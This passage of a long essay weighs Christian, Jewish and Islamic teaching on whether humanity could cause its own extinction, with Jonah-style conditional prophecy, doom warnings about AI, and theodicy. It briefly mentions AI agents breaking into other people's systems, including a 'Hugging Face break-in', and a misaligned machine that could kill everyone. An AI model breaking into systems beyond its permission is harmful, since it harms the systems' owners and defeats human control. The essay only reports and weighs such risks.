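If God is waiting for people to repent before he returns, human extinction would create a problem, because nobody would be left to meet the condition. God could return anyway and raise the dead, but then his return would not have depended on a response from the living. Or he could make sure that humanity lasts long enough to respond, but that would again guarantee its survival. The idea that the date of his return can change therefore does little to help someone who thinks extinction is possible. That includes the priest Peter Wygnański, who drew on Hays's work but needs the stronger claim that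 humanity could fail permanently.

The delay does matter in one way, because it has given people time to invent the means to wipe out humanity. If Christ had returned in the first century, Christians would never have faced the question.

### Truth and success

Gaine objects that Hays and his colleagues partly confuse a prophecy's truth with its success. Jonah's warning succeeded because Nineveh repented, but a warning can work without being true. A parent who says a monster lives in the road may keep a child out of traffic. Hays says Jesus assumed people would respond rightly, but doesn't explain why Jesus would have assumed this. If the assumption was mistaken, it is a poor defence of the prediction.

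Gaine looks for a better defence in Thomas Aquinas, who asks in the question on *Prophecy* in the *Summa Theologiae* whether a prophecy can be false. Aquinas says it cannot, because a prophet learns from God as a pupil learns from a teacher, and the same knowledge can't be true in the teacher's mind and false in the pupil's. He then has to explain the cases of Nineveh and of Hezekiah, who lived another fifteen years after Isaiah told him to prepare for death.

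Aquinas answers that God knows both what will happen and where present causes are leading, but may show a prophet only where the causes are leading. On this view, Isaiah's words meant that Hezekiah's body was in a condition that led to death. A doctor could have said the same and been right, even if the patient later recovered. Jonah's words meant that Nineveh's conduct called for its destruction, which was also true.

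In *The Division of Prophecy* Aquinas uses this distinction to sort prophecies into three kinds.

| Kind of prophecy | What God shows the prophet | Example | Can the event fail to happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predestination | What God himself will do | A virgin will conceive | No |
| Foreknowledge | What people will freely do | Peter will deny Jesus | No |
| Threat | Where present causes are leading | Nineveh will fall | Yes |

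Gaine suggests that Jesus's words about his generation could be true in the same way as a threat. During his ministry people were preaching the kingdom, healing the sick and responding in large numbers. These causes were leading towards an early return, which was delayed when they weakened. On this reading the prediction would be true of the causes then at work, but Gaine admits that Jesus never named them. Gaine infers them from the fact that the return did not happen. Defenders of almost any failed prediction could save it by finding a missing condition afterwards. Aquinas himself seems to have read the prediction as one about what would actually happen.

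Aquinas's classification is more useful for assessing the survival guarantee. Christ's return and the resurrection are things God will do himself, so prophecies of them can't fail. Humanity's survival until then depends partly on what people choose. Aquinas puts promises in the same class as threats because both can depend on causes that change, though he adds that God is readier to soften a punishment than to withdraw a benefit. A believer who relies on a promise of survival therefore has to show that it is unconditional. It isn't enough that the promise states no condition, since Jonah's message was conditional without stating one.

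In Jeremiah 18, God promises to build up kingdoms on the understanding that they will not turn to evil. Someone who thinks extinction is possible could argue that God's promise of human survival carries the same condition. This is a better argument than Wygnański's comparison between the species and a person who wastes a vocation, because it explains how a real promise could go unfulfilled without God having lied. It also doesn't put the resurrection in doubt. But Paul assures the Thessalonians that some people will be alive to meet Christ. He attaches no demand to this assurance, so it looks more like foreknowledge than a conditional promise.

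### Warnings that aim to be wrong

Modern philosophers have revived Jonah's problem in secular form. Hans Jonas, a German Jewish philosopher who studied with Günther Anders, argued that technology now has effects too large and too distant for anyone to predict well. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in English in 1984, he proposed giving a prediction of doom priority over a hopeful one when the whole human future is at stake. He thought nobody had the right to gamble with humanity's existence, though people may gamble with many other things.

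Jonas's rule, which favours the worse prediction, resembles Jeremiah's reply to Hananiah because in both the person who offers reassurance has more to prove. The rule works best when only one side predicts disaster. In the argument over AI both sides often do, and then the rule can't choose between the two catastrophes. The columnist Russell Moore, for example, fears both an arms race and what would happen if one country gave up AI alone.

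Jonas also saw that people who prevent a disaster may look foolish afterwards. He wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists when things turn out well, and that "to have been wrong may have been their merit."

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy called this the Jonah paradox, after both Jonas and the prophet. He writes in *The Mark of the Sacred* that every prophet of doom must describe the catastrophe as inevitable in order to prevent it (quoted in Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox*, 2015).

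An ordinary warning contains no paradox. *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (Dupuy, 2020) gives the example of Bison Futé, the French service that forecasts holiday traffic. It announces jams so that drivers will leave at other times. If they do, nobody accuses it of lying, because it was describing what would happen if drivers kept to their plans. Aquinas would have recognised this as a forecast from causes.

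Dupuy thinks this kind of warning is too weak for the worst dangers, because people can know that a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it. His *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* retells a parable by Anders in which Noah, tired of warning people who ignore him, puts on sackcloth and ashes as if someone in his family had died. He tells the crowd that they are the dead he is mourning. They ask when they died, and he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark, so that what Noah said "may become false".

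Dupuy calls it absurd to say that we should treat catastrophe as certain in order to avoid it. Many people have taken this to be his advice, and he complains that they are wrong. If everyone were certain of the catastrophe, they would give up. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who thought that people help to bring about war when they are certain it will come, and also when they are certain of peace, because they grow careless.

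In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy asks people to think of the future as fixed, with the catastrophe written into it, and to look back on the present from there. This seems to defeat itself, because if their fear works perfectly, there will be no catastrophe in the future for them to fear. So he adds the words "barring an accident". The catastrophe stays in the future with a small probability, ε, which is enough to frighten people into preventing it with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, people would lose the fear that leads them to prevent the catastrophe.

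People stay careful only while they think the danger is real, but this doesn't require a fixed future. In the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy says that a merely possible catastrophe would not motivate us enough, since it might equally not happen. Yet people insure their houses without believing that a fire is certain. Dupuy may be right that they find it harder to believe in the end of the world than in a house fire, but that is a psychological claim, and it would need evidence about how people respond to different warnings.

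Jaspers's remark about peace applies to some believers in providence. A person who is certain that humanity will survive, and forgets that God may keep his promise through human precautions, could become careless in the way Jaspers feared.

### Jonah and the AI companies

Russell P. Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, applies the story of Jonah to AI. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, he suggests that people who predict destruction by AI may make their listeners more devoted to AI. He fears that investors and engineers will turn to a technology that sounds powerful enough to kill everyone, as the Ninevites turned to the God who had threatened them. His example is Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which a telephone network becomes conscious and wipes out humanity. Tim Berners-Lee later said the story had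 helped inspire him to create the web.

Johnson also notices that religious and technological prophecies of doom are usually conditional. Some people will be spared if they are faithful, or if developers align AI with human values. But while a religious prophet asks his hearers to repent, AI's prophets, as Johnson describes them, ask developers to work on alignment. He thinks this encourages companies to spend more on building the dangerous technology. He cites Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who sum up their suspicion as "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster" in their book *The AI Con*.

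This describes some warnings fairly but fits others badly. Jacob Coxon gave up his job to issue his warning, and Dario Amodei wants slower development, though he still runs a company that builds AI. Johnson's comparison also leaves open whether the warnings are true, just as Nineveh could have been in danger whatever Jonah hoped to gain.

### Telling a warning that worked from a false alarm

Moses's rule is no help with predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. Anyone who applies the rule will therefore find only failures. An essay on AI doom from the Social Science Research Council treats warnings about AI as expressions of ancient anxieties that should matter less to policymakers. It mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates predicted for the end of the world. The list is a good reason to distrust people who calculate the end from Scripture,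 but it is much weaker evidence about AI, partly because no correct prediction of extinction could ever appear on it.

Survival also proves little when the warner gave only a probability. Take Evan Hubinger's figure for extinction within a decade as exactly ten per cent, and imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that he is right and that there is no danger at all. If the decade passes safely, her confidence in his figure should fall from 50 per cent to:

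(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 per cent

She expected survival on both views, so surviving barely helps her choose between them. If people had taken precautions that halved the risk, her confidence should fall only to about 49 per cent.

Better evidence comes from what people did after the warning. Pate complains that if prophecies are conditional, their defenders can explain away any failure, since they can always cite some of people's faults or virtues. He is more willing to accept the excuse when people visibly repented, as they did in Nineveh. The change must also be one that could have removed the danger, and fasting, which might turn away an angry God, would have no effect on a misaligned machine.

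Comparing those who heeded a warning with those who didn't can help test it. If two companies run similar AI agents and only one adds the controls that researchers recommend, a difference in their accident records would count for or against the warning. There is only one humanity, so for extinction the comparison has to be between smaller accidents of the same kind.

Near misses are also evidence, but people read them in opposite ways. Dupuy says that the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, concluded that deterrence had failed and that "We lucked out." Dupuy wonders whether the repeated scares instead kept leaders from growing complacent. The danger was real on either reading. The Hugging Face break-in was also dangerous, but it does not show that AI agents could kill everyone, which would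 take far greater abilities.

A warning is easier to judge later if the person giving it says in advance what would remove the danger, as Jeremiah did when he told the crowd in the Temple to amend their ways. If AI companies adopt the evaluators and common limits that Amodei proposes, and their agents stop breaking into other people's systems, his warning will deserve some of the credit. If companies ignore him and the break-ins stop anyway, he will have been wrong about something and, unlike Micah's defenders, won't be able to claim that people listened.

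## What do Judaism and Islam say about humanity ending itself?

Noah, Jonah and Jeremiah appear in the Hebrew Bible, which Jews interpret without Paul's letters, the Christian creeds or any expectation that Christ will return. Muslims also honour Noah and Jonah as prophets, but they take their beliefs about the end of the world from the Qur'an and from hadiths, which are reports of what Muhammad said and did. Jews and Muslims have written much less than Christians about whether humanity could wipe itself out, so most of the evidence comes from old texts written about other concerns.

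### Would God's oath stop a flood of fire?

The Babylonian Talmud, a record of rabbinic debate largely completed by about 600, contains a story about the day God gave the Torah at Mount Sinai. The noise frightens the kings of the world, who run to the pagan prophet Balaam and ask whether another flood is coming. Balaam tells them that God has sworn never to send one. The kings suggest that God might send a flood of fire instead, and Balaam replies that God has sworn not to destroy all flesh. Hadran's *Zevachim 116* gives the story in Hebrew and English.

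In the English version Balaam adds "in any manner", but the translators supplied those words to explain the Hebrew. *Midrash su Isaia 54:9*, on hebrewbible.app, has a more explicit telling, in which Balaam calls the kings fools and says God will send neither kind of flood. Abraham reasons similarly in Genesis Rabbah, an early collection of rabbinic commentary, when he pleads for Sodom and asks whether God means to evade his oath by using fire instead of water. God still burns Sodom, though this destroys only one city and its neighbours.

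Yitzhak Grossman (2024), a rabbinic judge, contrasts Balaam's answer with another Talmudic passage, Sotah 11a, which implies that the oath covered only floods. In it, Pharaoh's advisers are choosing a way to kill the Israelites and expect God to repay them in kind. They reject fire and the sword, which God might use against them, and settle on drowning because God has sworn not to send another flood. If the oath had also covered fire, they would have had no reason to prefer water to fire.

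The rabbis explain the advisers' mistake in two ways. One is that God had sworn not to flood the whole world but could still drown one nation. The other is that God would not bring the water to the Egyptians, but they would go and fall into it themselves. The second explanation is the closest the debate comes to self-destruction, because the Egyptians ride into the sea by choice and God keeps his word. Balaam reads the oath more broadly, so that God may not burn the world either, but he doesn't say what God would do if people burned it.

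### A promise to one people

In a passage of the Talmud in Sefaria's *Avodah Zarah Mishnah 09*, Rav Hinnana bar Pappa takes a verse of Isaiah to mean that God has sworn a separate oath not to destroy the Jewish people. Jeremiah 31:35-36 goes further, because it covers destruction by anyone, not just by God. It says that Israel will stop being a nation only if the sun, moon and stars stop keeping their order. If there will always be Jews, there will always be human beings, so this passage is probably the best argument in the Hebrew Bible for a guarantee of human survival.

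Jeremiah's promise still allows terrible losses. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about a third of the world's Jews, and the philosopher Hans Jonas concluded that God had no power to stop them. A believer can say that the promise held, because the Jewish people survived, but by that reasoning it would also hold through an AI catastrophe that killed most of humanity.

### Six thousand years

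In Hadran's *Sanhedrin 97*, Rav Ketina says the world will last six thousand years and then lie in ruins for a thousand. The pattern follows the sabbatical year, when Jewish farmers leave their land fallow after six years of work. The school of Elijah divides the six thousand years into two thousand of chaos, two thousand of Torah and two thousand for the Messiah.

The Jewish year 5787 began in September 2026, so on this scheme 213 years remain after it ends. A believer who took the figure literally would have to reject Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction in the next decade and give up the very long future that longtermists hope to protect.

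Rabbis had reasons not to treat the scheme as a timetable. Abaye thought the ruin would last two thousand years, and a scroll found in the Roman archives dated the end of the world to the year 4291, about AD 531. Rabbi Yonatan cursed people who calculate the end, because once their date passed without the Messiah, they would say he was never coming.

They also disagreed about whether redemption depends on what people do. Rabbi Eliezer said that Israel will not be redeemed unless it repents. Rabbi Yehoshua answered that God would give the Jews a king as cruel as Haman, who tries to kill them all in the Book of Esther, and then they would repent. In Hadran's *Sanhedrin 98*, the two men quote verses at each other until Yehoshua cites an angel's oath in Daniel that fixes the time of the end, and Eliezer has no reply.

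A later rabbi, Yehoshua ben Levi, tried to reconcile both views. In Isaiah 60:22 God says of the redemption, "in its time I will hasten it", which sounds like a contradiction. Yehoshua ben Levi explained that God will bring redemption early if people deserve it, and otherwise it will come at its set time. Christopher Hays and his colleagues also think that repentance brings the end closer, but the rabbi's version adds a latest possible date.

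None of these rabbis suggests that there might be nobody left to redeem. Even for Eliezer, the penalty for not repenting is a longer exile. Still, they did not find the promised end reassuring. Ulla and Rabbah both said they wanted the Messiah to come but did not want to be there to see it.

Abaye asked Rabbah why he was afraid, since a life of study and kindness should protect him. Rabbah replied that sin might cancel the protection. He had in mind Jacob, who was terrified of meeting his brother Esau even though God had promised to keep him safe. If Rabbah was right, any divine promise is a doubtful reason for calm.

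The medieval philosopher and jurist Moses Maimonides limited this worry by ruling in his law code, the *Mishneh Torah*, that God never withdraws a good thing he has promised through a prophet. He explained elsewhere that the promise to Jacob was private, so sin could cancel it. God made his oath after the Flood to Noah, his sons and every living creature, so it looks much more like a promise God won't withdraw. That doesn't settle whether the oath covers destruction by human beings.

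### Maimonides on a world without end

Maimonides thought that the world would probably last forever. He argues in the *Guide for the Perplexed* (1904 translation), written around 1190, that Jews must believe God created the universe but need not believe it will end. He accepts that whatever begins in the course of nature must also end, but says that the universe came from God's will and can last as long as God wills.

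In the next chapter of the *Guide*, Maimonides argues that, according to Scripture, the world is permanent. King Solomon writes in Ecclesiastes that nothing can be added to God's works or taken from them, and Maimonides concludes that they are perfect and so have no reason to change. He reads prophecies of falling stars and rolled-up skies as poetic descriptions of the fall of kingdoms. He treats the claim that the world will last six thousand years as the opinion of a single rabbi, and points out that a world in ruins for a thousand years still exists.

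A permanent world need not have people in it, though. Later in the *Guide*, Maimonides denies that the universe exists for our sake. He might have answered that species are among the world's permanent features, as Aristotle believed, but fossils have since shown that species die out.

### The boy on the ladder

The rabbis gave much more practical advice about danger than about the end of the world. The Torah promises long life to anyone who honours their parents, and to anyone who sends a mother bird away before taking her young. In the Talmud (Kiddushin 39b), a father tells his son to climb up and fetch some chicks. The boy obeys, sends the mother bird away, and falls to his death on the way down.

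Rabbi Jacob concluded that the long life must be in the world to come. But others had taught that nobody comes to harm while carrying out a commandment, and the boy was carrying out two. The Talmud's answer is that the ladder was rickety, and people should not rely on a miracle where harm is likely. Even the prophet Samuel, on an errand from God, feared that King Saul would kill him. A believer who thinks God has promised that humanity will survive could learn from both answers that she may have misunderstood the promise, and that she should guard against likely harm anyway.

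Jewish law also requires people to try to save life when they are not sure that anyone is in danger. According to the Mishnah, the law collection on which the Talmud comments, any possible danger to life overrides the Sabbath. If a building collapses and nobody knows whether anyone is under it, people must dig, even on the Sabbath.

Later authorities set limits. In the eighteenth century, Ezekiel Landau of Prague ruled that doctors could dissect a body for medical knowledge only if a patient who needed that knowledge was already there. If possible future patients were reason enough, he said, people could also grind medicines on the Sabbath in case somebody fell ill. His limit does not apply to AI safety research, though its beneficiaries are also hypothetical, because he was deciding when people may break another law, and researchers can study AI without breaking one.

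In another passage of the Mishnah, judges in capital cases warn witnesses that whoever destroys one life has, in a sense, destroyed a whole world, because everyone descends from Adam. The judges add that when Cain killed Abel, he was guilty of the blood of his brother and of all the descendants Abel would have had. Longtermists make a related argument when they count unborn generations among the losses of extinction.

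The most quoted Jewish warning about destroying the world comes from Ecclesiastes Rabbah 7:13, which appears in Sefaria's *Tikkun Olam*. God shows Adam the trees of Eden and tells him not to ruin the world, because "there will be no one to mend it after you". The Shalom Hartman Institute's *The Natural World Threatened by Human Destruction* uses the passage to call for restraint and precaution, since people cannot repair creation if they ruin it.

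The rest of the passage is about death more than the environment. God warns that Adam will also bring death on Moses. In a parable that follows, a child born in prison asks the king what he has done wrong, and the king says he is there because of his mother's crime. The rabbis were explaining why good people die, not discussing extinction, but their example of someone who suffers for a mistake made before his birth applies well to future generations. The warning also doesn't promise Adam any rescue.

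### Jewish writers on AI

Jewish writers have published much about AI, but little of it addresses whether God would allow machines to kill everyone. Many of them turn to the golem, a clay figure from Jewish legend that a rabbi brings to life. About sixty years ago the historian Gershom Scholem called the computer a modern golem. *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes his warning that such a creature may "outgrow that control and develop destructive potentialities". The legend illustrates the alignment problem rather well, but it is about makers and contains no doctrine of providence.

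Others mention the danger only briefly. Mosaic's *What Artificial Intelligence Has in Store for Judaism* (2024) lists threats to human safety but mostly discusses how AI will affect traditional Jewish life. In *The creeping dangers of AI*, Rabbi Pinchas Goldschmidt, who leads the Conference of European Rabbis, describes governments beginning to recognize the need for regulation. The article's subheading, citing the Hasidic masters, recommends faith that the world is developing for the good. Such faith might make someone hopeful, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody will build a fatal machine.

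A writer in Reconstructing Judaism's *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence* suspects that companies talked up existential danger just as the press was noticing their models' weaknesses. This suspicion, like Gavin Merrifield's, has nothing to do with religion.

In April 2026 Joseph Potasnik, an Orthodox rabbi from Brooklyn, quoted Moses's last speech to the Israelites in an address to religious leaders and representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) also quotes Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone, who fears that people who believe AI has a soul may turn it into an idol.

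### Whom will the Hour find alive?

Muslims call the end of the world the Hour. In the Qur'an (7:187), God tells Muhammad to answer that only God knows when it will come, and that it will come suddenly. In a well-known hadith, the angel Gabriel appears as a stranger and asks Muhammad when the Hour will come. Muhammad replies that he knows no more about it than the man asking.

Muhammad described signs that the end of the world is near. Some are social changes, such as barefoot shepherds competing to put up tall buildings. Ten greater signs are more obvious, and include the appearance of a great deceiver, the return of Jesus, the release of Gog and Magog, a sunrise in the west and a fire that drives people to the place where God will gather them. Several of these require people on earth, so a Muslim who takes them literally and thinks they have not happened yet has a strong reason to believe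 that AI cannot kill everyone first.

Other hadiths say more plainly that people will be alive when the Hour comes. In al-Bukhari's collection, which Sunni Muslims regard as the most reliable, it comes while two men have a cloth spread out to sell, and before another man can eat the food he has lifted to his mouth. These reports describe what people will be doing, whereas Christians have to infer from Paul and the creeds that Christ will find people alive.

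But according to hadiths in Sahih Muslim, a collection of almost equal standing, God will send a gentle wind before the Hour to take the soul of every believer, and the Hour will come only upon the worst of humanity. Some Christians expect the church to last on earth until the end, whereas in these hadiths the believers die before the rest of humanity.

Then, in Qur'an 39:68, a trumpet sounds and everyone in the heavens and on earth falls dead, except those whom God spares. At a second blast, the dead rise. Muslims who read this literally expect God to cause human extinction, or something very close to it, as a prelude to judgement. If the signs and the hadiths are reliable, they rule out an earlier extinction caused by people.

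Twelver Shia Muslims, the largest Shia group, have an additional reason to expect survival. They believe that God always keeps an imam, a divinely appointed guide, on earth, and that the present one has been in hiding since the ninth century. According to a saying in *al-Kafi*, their most respected hadith collection, if only two people were left, one would be the guide. This would rule out extinction but still allow the population to fall to two.

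### A promise with an exception

God also makes Muslims a promise about their own community, the ummah. It appears in *The Book of Tribulations and Portents of the Last Hour* in Sahih Muslim (hadith 2889). Muhammad's companion Thawban reports that Muhammad asked God not to let famine destroy the ummah, nor let an outside enemy destroy it "root and branch". God granted both requests and said that nobody can change his decisions, so this promise, unlike Jonah's prophecy, does not seem open to revision.

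In this hadith, God's protection of Muslims from outside enemies has an exception. In Muslim and Quran's translation, *Hadith 26568*, no outside enemy will wipe out the Muslims even if the whole world unites against them, but some Muslims will kill or imprison others. In Tohed's *Mukhtasar Sahih Muslim*, God protects them "until the Muslims themselves begin to destroy one another". The Arabic text at Alim has *hatta*, which usually means "until".

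On both readings, the promise doesn't protect Muslims from themselves, but the readings differ on outside enemies. If God is only contrasting those enemies with civil war, his protection against them is permanent. If he means "until", it might lapse once Muslims turn on each other, and an outsider could then destroy them.

In the hadith Amrayn lists as *Sahih Muslim 2890a*, Muhammad says that he made three requests and God granted two. God agreed that neither famine nor drowning would destroy the ummah, but refused to prevent bloodshed within it. The hadith is awkward for anyone who thinks God shields people from man-made disasters, because in it he grants protection from natural disasters but not from human violence.

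In another hadith that Thawban reports, a group of Muslims will remain true to the faith until God's command comes. Commentators usually connect this command with the gentle wind. The exception therefore allows for civil war among Muslims on almost any scale, but apparently not one that kills them all.

It is hard to say whether AI falls under the promise or the exception, and nobody should risk many lives on the answer. A writer in Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?* argues that AI differs from nuclear bombs because it makes its own decisions, and complains that Muslim countries are racing to invest in it. If a system built in California attacked everyone, a Muslim might call it an outside enemy and trust the promise. The case would look more like the exception if Muslim governments had paid for the system and Muslim engineers had helped to build it.

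### God can replace a people

In Qur'an 47:38, God tells Muslims who are reluctant to spend their wealth in his cause that if they turn away, he will replace them with another people. Such warnings could make readers doubt that humanity is indispensable, but this one threatens a community, not the species, since the replacements would also be human.

Qur'an 35:15-17 is broader and addresses all people. God tells them that they need him while he needs nobody, and that he could easily remove them and bring "a new creation". The verses describe only what God could do, so they don't contradict the hadiths about people alive at the Hour. But they count against the argument that God would never let humanity die out because he needs us for his plans.

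Al-Tabari, a historian and commentator who died in 923, records a story about an earlier replacement. In it, jinn, invisible beings whom God made from fire, lived on the earth before humans. They spread corruption and killed each other, so God sent angels who drove them out to the islands and mountains. Al-Tabari tells this story while explaining Qur'an 2:30, in which God announces that he will place a *khalifa* on earth.

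### Trustees

Many modern Muslims translate *khalifa* as "trustee" or "steward". Older commentators also understood it as "successor", either to the jinn or to earlier human generations. When God announces that he will place a *khalifa* on earth, the angels ask why he would choose a creature who will spread corruption and shed blood. God replies that he knows what they do not know. He does not deny that humans will do this.

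In Qur'an 33:72 God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear. Human beings accept it, and God calls them unjust and ignorant. Commentators usually take the trust to be moral responsibility. In both verses people receive a duty, with no promise that they will carry it out well.

Superintelligence could complicate this duty. *Answering Divine Love*, an academic paper on Islam and superintelligence, says that premodern Sunni commentators thought knowledge and stewardship set humans apart from angels. It argues that both distinctions will disappear once machines exceed us in intelligence and power, and proposes that humans are special because they can respond to God's love, an idea from the medieval mystic Ibn al-Arabi. That may be a safer basis for human dignity. But humans would still have their duties as trustees if machines became more intelligent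 than them, and they ought to think hard before creating a rival that could take away what they were entrusted with.

The second caliph, Umar, applied the idea of trust to people not yet born. After the Muslim conquests, his soldiers expected him to divide the captured farmland among them. He kept much of it as common property and said he would have divided it if not for the Muslims still to come.

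### The camel, the plague and the sapling

A man asked Muhammad whether to tie up his camel and trust in God, or leave it loose and trust in God. Muhammad told him, "Tie it and trust." Al-Tirmidhi, who recorded the exchange in the ninth century, noted that an earlier critic had rejected it. Later scholars have accepted it in other versions.

Umar gave a fuller answer, and its source is more reliable. Al-Bukhari reports that Umar was travelling to Syria in about 638 when he heard of plague there and decided to turn back. One of his commanders, Abu Ubayda, asked whether he was running away from God's decree. "Yes," said Umar, "from God's decree to God's decree." He compared himself to a man whose camels come to a valley with one green side and one barren side. The man would be grazing them by God's decree on either side, but he would be foolish to choose the barren one.

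Umar answered the idle argument much as Chrysippus and Calvin did. An AI company that delayed a dangerous release could give the same answer to anyone who accused it of lacking faith.

Another hadith, which al-Bukhari includes in his book on manners, *al-Adab al-Mufrad*, concerns the end of the world. Anas ibn Malik, who served Muhammad as a boy, reported him saying that anyone holding a palm sapling when the Hour arrives should plant it if he can. Date palms take years to bear fruit, so the sapling would never feed anyone.

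Ozy Brennan argued that a Christian who trusts God to prevent extinction makes no difference by working against it. The man with the sapling also makes no difference, but Muhammad tells him to plant it anyway, so his duty doesn't depend on success. This is a good reply to people who give up because they think disaster is certain. It is less useful to a donor who wants to know whether AI safety or malaria nets will do more good.

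### Muslim writers on existential risk

There is less Muslim writing on extinction than Jewish writing on AI. A plan for a group called *Muslims for Effective Altruism* listed basic material on Islam and effective altruism among the things still to be written. *Humanity and AI*, published in the Ahmadiyya weekly Al Hakam, mentions the fear that superintelligence could be humanity's last invention. The Yaqeen Institute's *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* focuses on bias, lost jobs and concentrated power, but its proposal to judge a technology's purposes before its harms set in would apply to extinction too.

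Yaqub Chaudhary goes further in *The Future and the Artificial*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He wants people to keep the option of refusing AI. He also thinks enthusiasts exaggerate its achievements in order to promise a kind of paradise, so his case for refusing it doesn't depend on believing that it will soon be superintelligent.

The anthropologist Lili Di Puppo asked Sufis, followers of Islam's mystical tradition, about such threats during fieldwork in Belgium and France. In *The egos are running wild!* (2026), she reports that they trace dangers to humankind to a flawed relationship with the world, which they think reflects people's spiritual flaws. They may be right about why people race to build dangerous machines, but humble engineers can also make fatal mistakes, so the machines would still need testing even if people overcame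 their egos.

Her fieldwork covers a few circles and should not be taken as the view of nearly two billion Muslims. Caroline Tee, an anthropologist of Islam, is leading a larger study of how Muslims in Britain and France respond to pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. She says in the University of Chester's *Research project explores Muslim responses to existential risks facing humanity* that Islam is "particularly under-represented" in discussions of existential risk. The study is funded until May 2027, and the Templeton Religion Trust's *Muslims, the Secular, and Existential Risk* describes it so far as one of "vision, intent, and method".

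## Why would a good God permit a self-inflicted extinction?

In the Qur'an, the angels ask God why he would put on earth a creature that will shed blood, and he replies that he knows what they do not. Philosophers have asked much the same question about plagues and genocides and have tried to give fuller answers, usually assuming that somebody survives.

Three things would make it especially hard to explain why God let humanity kill itself off. Nobody on earth could undo the extinction. It would kill billions of people who had no part in the decision, many of them infants. And no later generation could learn from it. Smaller disasters share some of this, since death is already final for each person who dies, and most people who die in wars did not start them. But after a war, survivors can bury the dead, punish the guilty and write better treaties, and many explanations of why God permits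 wars rely on those survivors.

### Freedom for a few

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1955 that evil is logically incompatible with a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* points out, those three perfections rule out evil only if such a God could have no good reason to permit it, which Mackie also needed to show.

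Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher, answered Mackie in *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974) by describing a reason God might have for permitting evil. A world in which people freely do good is worth more than a world without freedom. God can create free people, but he can't make them freely do right, because he would be settling their choices for them. Perhaps everyone he could have created would have freely done wrong at least once. As long as that is possible, God and evil are compatible. Plantinga called this a defence rather than a theodicy, because he was not claiming to know God's actual reason.

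This explains why God might let the laboratory director choose to release her fatal AI system, but not why he would let the system kill people. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne tried to explain this by arguing that choices matter more when people have real power to help or hurt each other. On his view, if God cancelled every harmful result, we would be like children with toy guns, unable to do each other real harm.

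That is a good reason for God to let some harmful plans succeed, but it doesn't require him to permit extinction. If he permitted murder and war but always kept some people alive, we would still have a great deal of responsibility. Swinburne himself thinks God may let people suffer only up to a limit. Extinction would also end everyone else's freedom. If God values free choice enough to respect the director's, he presumably also values the choices that eight billion other people would have made.

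Wygnański compares humanity to a young believer who is free to squander a vocation, but that believer loses only their own vocation. Humanity doesn't make decisions as one person does, and a child in Lagos killed by an AI system from California would have had no part in the decision to build it. Christians who believe that everyone suffers for Adam's sin could reply that people have always shared the consequences of what a few have done. That reply makes extinction less exceptional, but it doesn't make God's permitting it any easier to justify.

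The choice might also be a poor one for God to respect, because a developer who gambled with every human life could not fully understand what was at stake. The American philosopher and Episcopal priest Marilyn McCord Adams, in an essay in McBrayer and Howard-Snyder's *The Blackwell Companion to the Problem of Evil* (2013), argues that people can cause far more suffering than they can experience, and so more than they can imagine. Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot did not live long enough to undergo, one after another, all the sufferings they inflicted.

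Adams adds that innocent people sometimes cause terrible harm by accident or through a moment's inattention. If an AI system killed everyone because its goals were slightly wrong, perhaps nobody would have chosen extinction. The free-will defence would then explain only why God permitted somebody's carelessness.

### Can extinction form character?

In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the English philosopher John Hick argued that God made human beings immature and put them in a dangerous world so that they could mature through their own choices. In his view, people can't develop courage without danger or compassion without others in trouble, so a perfectly safe world would be more comfortable but would produce worse people.

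Hick's soul-making theodicy explains why God might permit the threat of extinction much better than it explains why God would permit extinction itself. People who work to prevent a catastrophe may become braver and less selfish, but they only need to believe that it could happen. God could stop it at the last moment without undoing any of their growth. A follower of Hick might object that God would then be deceiving people about the danger, but the danger would be real because God might still let a billion people die.

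Hick knew that suffering often crushes people, so he concluded that they must go on growing after death until all of them reach God. His theory is therefore compatible with extinction, since the last generation could finish growing in another life. But it doesn't explain why God would let them all die at once, because nobody would be left on earth to become kinder or wiser as a result.

Adams has a harsher objection, that the worst evils are "too bad to be used in moral education" because they destroy a person's ability to make sense of life, which ends that person's moral growth.

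### Reasons we could not see

The philosopher William Rowe imagined a fawn that burns in a forest fire started by lightning and dies slowly, in agony. *A problem in the theology of providence* quotes his conclusion that no greater good seems to require this. Philosophers who call themselves sceptical theists reply that not seeing a reason is evidence against there being one only if we would expect to see it. They think God's reasons are more like a flea in a room than an elephant. If you look in and see no elephant, there probably isn't one, but you learn very little from not seeing a flea.

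Sceptical theism deals with all three difficulties about extinction because it doesn't have to say what God's reason would be. God's reply to the angels in the Qur'an is an early version of this view. But a believer who adopts it can no longer say that God would never have a reason to permit extinction, because a mind too limited to judge why he permitted the Holocaust is also too limited to judge what else he might permit.

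Critics also worry that it would leave us with no reason to prevent anything, since any disaster might serve a good we can't see. Riedener answers that "God's unfathomable values cannot act as a guide for us". That seems right, because the unseen good might just as easily depend on our preventing the disaster.

### Making it good to each victim

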